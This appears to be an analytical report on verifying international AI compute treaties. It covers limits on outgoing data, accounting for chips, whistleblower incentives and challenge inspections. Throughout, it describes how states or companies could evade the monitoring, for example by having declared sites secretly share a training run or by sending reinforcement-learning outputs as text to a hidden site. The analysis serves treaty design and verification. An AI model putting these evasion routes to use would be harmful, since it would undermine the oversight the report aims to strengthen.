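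Baker and colleagues designed the layers for projects that use thousands of advanced AI chips for several months, wherever the chips are. Rahman's 544-chip network is smaller, so even a complete set of layers might not reveal it. Baker and colleagues warn that a much lower threshold might lead to impractically intrusive checks on consumer devices, and that these devices may someday have the computing power of today's industrial hardware.

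Scher and Thiergart also worry that if developers could pool gaming cards for a large run, treaty verifiers might have to choose between missing the run and monitoring private computers. They expect informants or intelligence agencies to notice an attempt on that scale. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A, replies that communication delays and limited memory make many small chips much less useful than their combined speed suggests. This seems right for a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but it is less reassuring for a limit of 10^24, which even an inefficient network might be able to exceed.

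### Declared sites that join a hidden run

A state may be able to evade the limit without hiding any chips. Suppose the operators of 100 declared data centres say their chips are answering chatbot users' questions, but each centre uses a tenth of its chips to train a shared model. The chips are at their registered locations, and the model updates leave in encrypted traffic along with the chatbot's answers. No site does enough training by itself to exceed the limit.

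Limits on the data that can leave a group of chips could prevent this, because a model's answers take up much less space than updates to its parameters. Scher and Thiergart derive such a limit from Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B:

1. Meta did most of the training with groups of 128 H100s. In conventional training, such a group sends an update of about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second.
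2. Low-communication methods might make updates 100 times rarer and 100 times smaller. That would reduce the rate to about 13 megabytes per second, or 105 megabits.
3. A group that only runs the model needs to receive no more than 85 kilobytes of text per second, or 0.7 megabits, and sends less.
4. A limit of 1 megabit per second in each direction would therefore leave enough room for text and slow the distributed run about a hundredfold.

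The table shows how long one update to a 405-billion-parameter model would take to send. The compressed version assumes Covenant-72B's method, which sends about 0.22 bits per parameter and would reduce the update to 11 gigabytes.

| Speed of outgoing link | Uncompressed update, 16 bits per parameter | Compressed update |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kbit/s | 41 years | 205 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 75 days | 25 hours |
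| 100 Mbit/s | 18 hours | 15 minutes |

At 100 megabits per second, a group of chips could send a compressed update about as often as Covenant's participants did. At 1 megabit per second, each update would take so long to send that the group would have to train for about 14,000 steps between updates. The original DiLoCo experiments tested at most 2,000 steps between synchronisations, and results got slightly worse as the interval grew. At 5 kilobits per second, which might suit a site that sends out little besides inspection results, the chips could contribute fewer than two updates a year.

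Scher and Thiergart would enforce the limit with special network equipment, cameras and occasional inspections. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden transmitters, since a connection as fast as a 5G phone's could carry training updates. Metal enclosures around the chips could block radio signals.

The limit would make some ordinary work difficult. Loading Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days at 1 megabit per second, so the researchers suggest allowing periodic fast transfers, perhaps every 48 hours. Inspectors would need to restrict these transfers to approved incoming files, or the site could use them to send updates. Generating video might be impossible under the limit because video files are much larger than text.

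A more serious problem is that some training requires little data to leave the site. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempted answers, and developers train it on the successful ones. A declared site could produce the answers and send them as text to a hidden site, which would do the training. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 128 H100s produce about 8,000 tokens a second, which would take 0.14 megabits per second to send, well under the limit. They acknowledge that data limits would work less well if producing such text became most of the computation in training.

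### Allowing sites to run models but not train them

Verifiers could close this gap by checking a site's answers. They would record the site's incoming and outgoing data, choose some answers at random, and rerun the approved model on the same questions. If the results didn't match, the site might be running a different model or hiding other data in its replies.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes checks strict enough to leave less than 0.01% of a link's capacity for hidden data. On a 1-megabit link, that would be 100 bits per second, and the compressed update in the table would take 28 years to send. It also suggests erasing the chips' memory every few minutes, before a site can finish sending out a newly trained model. Its author thinks that either measure would probably stop training with current algorithms, and guesses that developers would need at least a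 year to find a way around them, assuming AI doesn't greatly speed up the research.

These checks would make distributed runs easier to deal with legally as well as technically. If a site may run only approved models, any training there is a violation, and inspectors don't have to prove that it belongs to a larger run. The drawback is that honest researchers would have to train their models at more closely supervised sites.

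*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that governments could add to existing AI hardware. Confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The goal is to make any evasion either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. In the comments, the author suggests verifying inference first and auditing finished models until ways of verifying training are ready. He or she also expects that checking only a model's total training FLOP would not be enough. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly lists the amount of computing power, safety tests and uses of a model among the things a system might verify.

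### What undeclared chips could do in a year

Planners still have to decide how much undeclared compute is too small to matter. At 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 performs about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. If S is the total stock of chips and u the undeclared share, the undeclared chips can perform

C = S × u × 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which gives these results:

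| Undeclared share | Chips | FLOP in one year | Proposed bans it could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 10^24, 10^25 and 10^27 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^24 and 10^25 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^24 and 10^25 |
| 0.001% | 200 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^24 |

To rule out a year-long run above 10^27 FLOP, governments would have to account for 99.8% of the chips. For 10^24 FLOP, they would have to account for 99.9998%, because 40 chips would be enough for a run of that size.

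Distributing a run wastes part of this computation, though the wasted operations still count towards a legal limit. Epoch AI's trend suggests that a run on the 100,000 chips spread across 100 sites would match a single-site run of about 10^27 FLOP. With 6,250 nodes of 16 chips, the trend gives about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Rahman's simulator would give a much lower figure for a network of that size, below 8 × 10^25 FLOP. A state that scattered its chips to avoid inspectors might therefore lose from 60% to more than 97% of the chips' useful work.

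Declared chips need accounting too. Operators would log every job, and inspectors would check that the jobs add up to all the hours the chips were available. If the measurements left 1% of the work unexplained, the gap at a site with 10,000 chips would be 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP a year. Across nearly 20 million declared chips, it would be about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, twice what the undeclared 0.5% of chips could do. Limits on outgoing data help because they stop a developer from combining the small amounts at each site into one training run.

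A state could also combine a little unexplained work at declared sites with a few hidden chips. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each at, for example, half the overall limit.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, points out in a note that the required accuracy increases as companies build more chips. If the world's stock grew to 200 million chips, keeping undeclared chips below 40,000 would require accounting for 99.98% of the total. The hidden stock would not grow if governments tracked every new chip, but better training methods would make it more useful.

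### How Plan A treats undeclared compute

Plan A assumes that some chips will stay hidden. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that 98.5% of existing chips could be traced through sales records and the size of the largest sites. The other 1.5% is a share of one country's chips, not the world's. China had roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including the median estimate of smuggled chips, so 1.5% would be about 27,000. Running at one site for a year, those chips could perform nearly 7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026.

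The authors estimate that a secret programme with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. They want the agreement to achieve its aims before then. They recognise that the agreement could not last once scattered, university-sized computers were enough to train dangerous AI.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that a deliberate effort by a competent Chinese programme could divert more, about 0.5% of the *world's* computing power. The author puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the agreement, or forcing the other parties to act, at around 20% over the first ten years. A co-author puts the risk of the agreement breaking down or seriously weakening at about 50%. These are personal judgements, but they imply that undeclared chips are the smaller danger.

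How much the owner of the hidden chips can achieve also depends on what they know about training AI. Plan A favours publishing training methods so that outsiders can judge safety. It estimates that a secret project could use 38% of the progress made under the agreement if nearly all research were public, compared with 7% under tight secrecy. Plan A therefore prefers to improve AI with more chips rather than better algorithms, because governments can guard chips more easily than they can stop algorithms from leaking.

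*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing but includes no procedures for making decisions. This is a practical problem for distributed runs, because the first evidence may be a few missing chips or an unexplained transfer. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of responses, from asking for clarification to more intrusive inspections, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. Governments could write these steps into a treaty so that neither side had to choose between ignoring weak evidence and abandoning the agreement.

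### The more hopeful case

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025), an Oxford report, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and some with existing hardware. This conclusion deserves weight because the report deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about the technical and political difficulties. Harack expects detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons, to be much harder to verify.

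That conclusion is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's because agreements differ in how much hidden computing they can tolerate. A 10^27 FLOP limit that allows for a few thousand missing chips looks achievable if both countries open their factories and data centres. A 10^24 limit requires near-perfect knowledge of where the world's chips are, which no method proposed so far seems able to provide.

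Harack also argues that research done now could make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a security risk. IFP, a think tank, recommends that the American government work with industry on a fully verifiable data centre, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without other countries' help. Amodo, the hardware company behind *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, is building a pilot system that records network traffic and recomputes results. The pilot covers one rack of Nvidia H200s, while Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring under a treaty might require a separate device for every AI chip in a data centre, or millions of devices in total.

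## Who could hide a distributed run

Hiding a distributed run requires a reason for secrecy, enough chips and money, and staff who keep quiet. A government is the most likely to have all of these. Large AI companies have the chips but little reason to hide what they do with them, and most other groups would struggle to get enough hardware. For a run of around 10^25 FLOP, though, a small company might manage.

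### Five possible evaders

Nobody appears to have documented a secret distributed run by any of these actors, so the entries below are rough judgements.

| Actor | Motive | Chips | Money | Skilled staff | Control over local records | Most likely to expose the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State breaking a treaty | Strong if it fears that rivals will cheat | Could leave some undeclared | Ample | Ample | High | Chips missing from sales and factory records, or an informant |
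| Large AI company | Weak under today's laws, stronger under a ban | Hundreds of thousands or more | Ample | Ample | Only its own logs | Chip-hours it can't explain, or an employee |
| Small company | Strong if a cap bans its product | Hundreds to a few thousand | Tens of millions of dollars | A small team | Little | Chip invoices or cloud bills |
| Criminal or extremist group | Weak, because downloaded models are cheaper | Few, except among smugglers | Varies widely | Hard to recruit | Little, apart from bribery | Chip purchases, or an informant |
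| Volunteer community | Belief in open AI, or token payments | Many, but other people own them | Little, unless tokens rise in value | A few engineers | None | Its own recruitment |

A state's main advantage is its control of the local evidence. It can keep a site's electricity bills out of the records and tell the police to ignore a complaint about noise. It can also leave chips off its first declaration, before any inspector arrives. But it doesn't control the sales records of foreign chip makers, and it can't be sure its engineers won't defect or talk to a foreign intelligence agency.

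China would also have an innocent explanation for heavy traffic between distant data centres. In 2022 its government approved the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan, under which data centres in the west, where land and electricity are cheaper, process data for the crowded east. The plan names eight national computing hubs, including Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and calls for fast connections between regions. A foreign agency that saw two of these hubs exchanging encrypted data every half hour would therefore have little evidence of a training run.

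The network is less useful for hiding chips, because its large data centres are well known and a treaty would require China to declare them. The greater risk is that some chips at declared sites join an unreported run. Inspectors would have to account for the hours the chips run or limit the data that can leave each site. There seems to be no public evidence that China has used the network to hide training.

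American companies connect their sites too. Transformer reports that Microsoft alone signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to link its data centres, according to Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis. A large company that wanted to break a rule would hardly need secret buildings, because it could train at its own data centres and misreport the work. Epoch AI thinks such companies are unlikely to train over the ordinary internet, since they can afford more efficient facilities. Reporting a large run under the EU and American laws also costs much less than scattering it. A treaty that banned large runs would give these companies a stronger motive to hide them, but inspectors would start with good records of what the companies had bought.

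Small companies have the skills for a distributed run, since they organised most of the public ones. They might also find the money, because the hardware for Rahman's simulated 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $31 million. Profiting from the model in secret would be harder. Selling a model reveals that it exists, and investors want to know what they are paying for. A trading firm that used the model only for its own trades would have no customers to hide it from and might not need outside investors. The firm's chip invoices or cloud bills would then be the best evidence, and a domestic regulator could demand them.

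Some criminal groups can obtain chips in large numbers. Senator Mark Warner's office, in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At $30,000 a chip, $100 million buys about 3,300 H100s, six times as many chips as the simulated run used. Criminals can also manage enough buildings, since the illegal miners in Selangor had 30 premises, close to the 34 sites in the simulation.

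But smugglers can sell their chips immediately for a profit, and training a large model takes far more skill than keeping mining machines running. A group that wants AI for fraud or an attack can download a capable model and train it a little further. Sixteen H100s would take about three months to reach the 10^23 FLOP limit that MIRI's draft treaty sets for such further training. The group could break the treaty without a distributed run, and a search for networks of sites would miss it.

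A volunteer community doesn't have to buy chips, but it has to recruit in public. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so it would have needed approval under MIRI's treaty, and inspectors could have learned of it from the announcements. Token payments might attract much more hardware. Epoch AI values the Bitcoin network's equipment and buildings at about $30 billion, and calculates that the same money would pay for a gigawatt AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Governments would easily find a volunteer network of that size, but they might struggle to stop it.

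### Rahman's ratings of countermeasures

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against states and against everyone else. The burden is what each countermeasure would impose on people who are not training AI in secret.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden | Does Rahman recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
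| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registering clusters with over 1,280 GB of fast memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

These ratings are judgements. Rahman gives reasons for them but no detection probabilities, so "high" could mean a 60% chance of catching an evader or a 95% chance. The registry's rating also depends on chips that can prove their location. Many existing chips lack the necessary firmware, and owners can't add it. A developer could combine these chips with newer, registered ones in the same run.

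None of the six measures rates above "medium" against a state. Rahman accepts that no single one would defeat a determined government, but hopes they will reinforce one another. For example, a memory limit forces the developer to use more sites, which need more staff who might reveal the run.

"Non-state" can mean anything from a multinational company to a small extremist group. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* separates commercial companies, well-resourced non-state groups and governments. It argues that monitoring equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering afterwards. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same principle. Evidence of tampering would be useful against a government that wants to appear compliant, but much less useful against a criminal group that doesn't care.

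The same study finds that the tools most needed for treaties are the least ready. It cites an estimate that chips that can securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Until then, verifiers would have to rely more on people.

### The chance that somebody talks

A distributed run needs installers, electricians and technicians at many addresses, while a single secure building can operate with a small team. Landlords and neighbours may also notice the equipment. Rahman therefore expects the risk of exposure to grow in proportion to the number of nodes.

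Suppose that n people could report a run, each with an independent probability p of doing so in any year. The chance that nobody reports it in t years is

(1 − p)^(n × t).

With 500 people, a 0.5% chance each per year and a two-year run, this is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. The run would almost certainly produce at least one report. But the 0.5% is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it:

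| Situation | People who could report | Chance for each person per year | Chance that nobody reports in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | 500 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Staff are loyal | 500 | 0.05% | 61% |
| Staff are afraid of punishment | 500 | 0.01% | 90% |
| Only 25 know the purpose | 25 | 0.5% | 78% |
| The network needs only 50 people | 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

A state could plausibly achieve any of the middle three situations. It can choose staff with security clearances, threaten their families, or tell electricians they are wiring an ordinary data centre. A company can also hide a data centre's purpose from its contractors, but it has less power to frighten them, and they can go to the police.

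The formula also treats each person's decision as independent, but the same loyalty or fear affects everyone in an organisation. Suppose a verifier thinks it equally likely that the staff match the starting assumption or that they are afraid. The chance that nobody reports is then about 46%, the average of the two results. If the verifier instead gave every person the average reporting rate of 0.255%, that chance would come out at only 8%. Treating people as independent can make a verifier far too confident that a lack of reports means compliance.

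A small network would also need fewer than five hundred people. At the failure rate Meta had with Llama 3, a 544-chip network would have about 190 failures in two years, or five or six at each of its 34 sites. A few technicians could handle those. Another of Rahman's simulated runs, which matches the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, has 625 sites with 50 older A100 chips each. If those chips failed equally often, the network would have about 15 failures a day, and a staff of several hundred would be much more plausible. Whistleblowers therefore seem most likely to expose the largest networks and may not reveal one that only just exceeds a 10^25 FLOP cap.

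People who don't know what a site is for can still help investigators. A technician may not know what the chips compute but still remember the other addresses on the repair list, as the men arrested in Selangor did. Their evidence could link the sites, which is often harder than finding one of them.

### Paying for information

Governments can offer money to encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties resulting from their reports and protects them from retaliation. Rahman notes that this programme has recovered billions of dollars.

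The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) would copy the model for export control violations. As Senator Mark Warner's office describes it, the Bureau of Industry and Security would set up a secure website for reports and pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines it collects. The Bureau would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. The bill provides no new money, so rewards and running costs would come from fines.

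The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, according to the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* page on wtfvote.us, a legislation tracker. The full House does not appear to have voted on either version by early December, so the reward programme is not yet law.

Even if it passes, the act will reward people only for reporting illegal chip exports. It could expose a hidden training run indirectly, but only if the run used smuggled chips. Rahman suggests a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs.

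An informant's reward would depend heavily on the size of the fine. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would support a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, which may be less than an AI engineer earns in a year. A fine of €15 million under the EU's AI Act would support €1.5 million to €4.5 million. Because rewards under the American bill come only from fines that the government collects, an informant might get nothing for exposing a foreign state or a bankrupt company. The bill also excludes known terrorists and criminals from rewards, although they may be the only people who know what a criminal group is doing. A reward programme for exposing hidden runs would work better if it guaranteed a minimum payment and helped informants abroad leave the country.

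### Inspections at short notice

A tip is more useful if inspectors can visit the address before anyone clears it out. Challenge inspections, held at short notice at a suspected site, are meant to allow this. Rahman cites as a precedent the inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities, 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022.

The New START treaty allowed each side at most 18 inspections a year, all at facilities the two countries had declared. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to the search for a hidden training run, because it allows a member to demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, but no government appears ever to have made such a demand. Governments seem willing to accept routine visits to known bases. Accusing another state of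 hiding something in a particular warehouse is a much bigger political step, and the accuser loses credibility if the warehouse turns out to contain only ordinary business servers.

An AI treaty could reduce this problem by giving each side a yearly quota of inspections that it can use without making an accusation. A quota of 18 would run out quickly in a search for a network of 34 sites hidden among thousands of ordinary buildings, so inspectors would need good information about where to look.

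Rahman expects that evidence from even one node could expose the rest. But newer training software can continue after losing a site, so inspectors should visit all suspected sites at the same time. Under a treaty, that would require enough inspectors and permission for simultaneous visits.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes more continuous inspection, in which inspectors work alongside the staff of AI companies and data centres and can question them about their work. Nuclear plants and banks already accept something similar. Such inspection should make it much harder for a known company to misreport its training. It would help less with a hidden site, whose staff the inspectors have never met.

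### Few actors with both means and motive

Heim and Pilz told Transformer that fears about decentralised training were overstated, because so few companies could supply the compute for a frontier run. Anyone else would have to find many sites and buy scarce chips, at a cost of millions or billions of dollars. Transformer adds that future models will probably need about ten times as much training compute, so the hardware will be even harder to hide. Epoch AI similarly concludes that the groups that want to train over the internet, which are volunteer networks and small companies, are unlikely to gather enough chips for a frontier run this decade.

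This argument is convincing as long as only frontier runs matter and developers' motives stay the same. The public networks support it, since Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4. But developers have no reason to hide today, and a ban would give them one. A cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP would also apply to runs far below the frontier. Epoch AI itself warns that if enforcement depends on large data centres, decentralised projects limit which models regulation can affect.

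Changes in training could also weaken the argument. Transformer points out that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges between chips than the initial stage of training, so it is easier to distribute. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, more than 800 nodes helped improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The nodes that generated answers used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. The developer still needs a good model to start from, but anyone can download one. Researcher Ege Erdil cautioned in Transformer that this was highly uncertain because reinforcement learning was less well understood.

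### The price a state would pay

Scher and Thiergart expect a state to accept the extra cost of splitting a run. A government willing to break a treaty presumably values the model highly, perhaps because it could bring a lasting military advantage, so it might not care whether the hardware costs 30% more or three times as much.

The argument assumes that money is the main constraint. If a treaty tracks new chips effectively, a state may be unable to buy more at any price, and it will care a great deal about how much training its hidden chips can do. Rahman's simulated 10^26 FLOP run uses about 75,000 chips but turns only about 3% of their capacity into useful training. A state that already controls the local records might therefore prefer larger sites to thousands of tiny ones. On the trend that Epoch AI extrapolated, 15 sites of 5,000 chips would waste only about 40% of the computation.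 Verifiers who expect a state to stay below 16 chips per site could be looking for sites that are far too small.

A state also has to consider what it would lose if the run were exposed. If it values the treaty for restraining a rival, losing the treaty could hurt it far more than losing the hardware. Governments would judge this differently, and the bitcoin mining cases offer little guidance because no treaty was at stake in them.

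### Whether anyone can govern dispersed computing

Some critics think the whole effort is misguided. Mueller (2024) argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* that what people call AI is a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software, with no clear line between AI and other computing and no state in charge of all of it. *It's Just Distributed Computing*, also by Mueller, examines five proposals for governing AI and finds that they would require control of all four parts of this system, so that governing AI "means total control of distributed computing."

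In its strongest form, this objection means that rules will have to reach everyone's computers to work, and that any rules narrow enough for people to tolerate will miss much of the computing that matters. Mueller thinks such proposals tend to be unworkable, to concentrate power to an extraordinary degree, or both, but does not call control impossible. Distributed training seems to strengthen the objection, because it replaces one conspicuous data centre with many sites that look like ordinary computing.

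Regulators can mostly separate AI computing from other computing when a run is very large, contrary to what the objection assumes. The most suitable chips are specialised and come from a few factories, so a verifier enforcing a 10^27 FLOP cap could track them and leave home computers and most internet traffic alone.

Mueller's case is much stronger if the cap is 10^24 FLOP. Forty untracked H100s could exceed that in a year, and consumer graphics cards might eventually be enough. Governments trying to enforce the cap could end up monitoring private computers and everyone's internet connections. This would be very intrusive, and if Rahman's rating of traffic monitoring is right, the internet monitoring would not work.

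Mueller would prefer to regulate particular uses of machine learning. Such rules could punish a bank for relying on an unsafe model, or a criminal for using a model to commit fraud, however the developer had trained it. They would do little to help a treaty verifier stop a state from training a dangerous model, because the state might never use it where outsiders could see.
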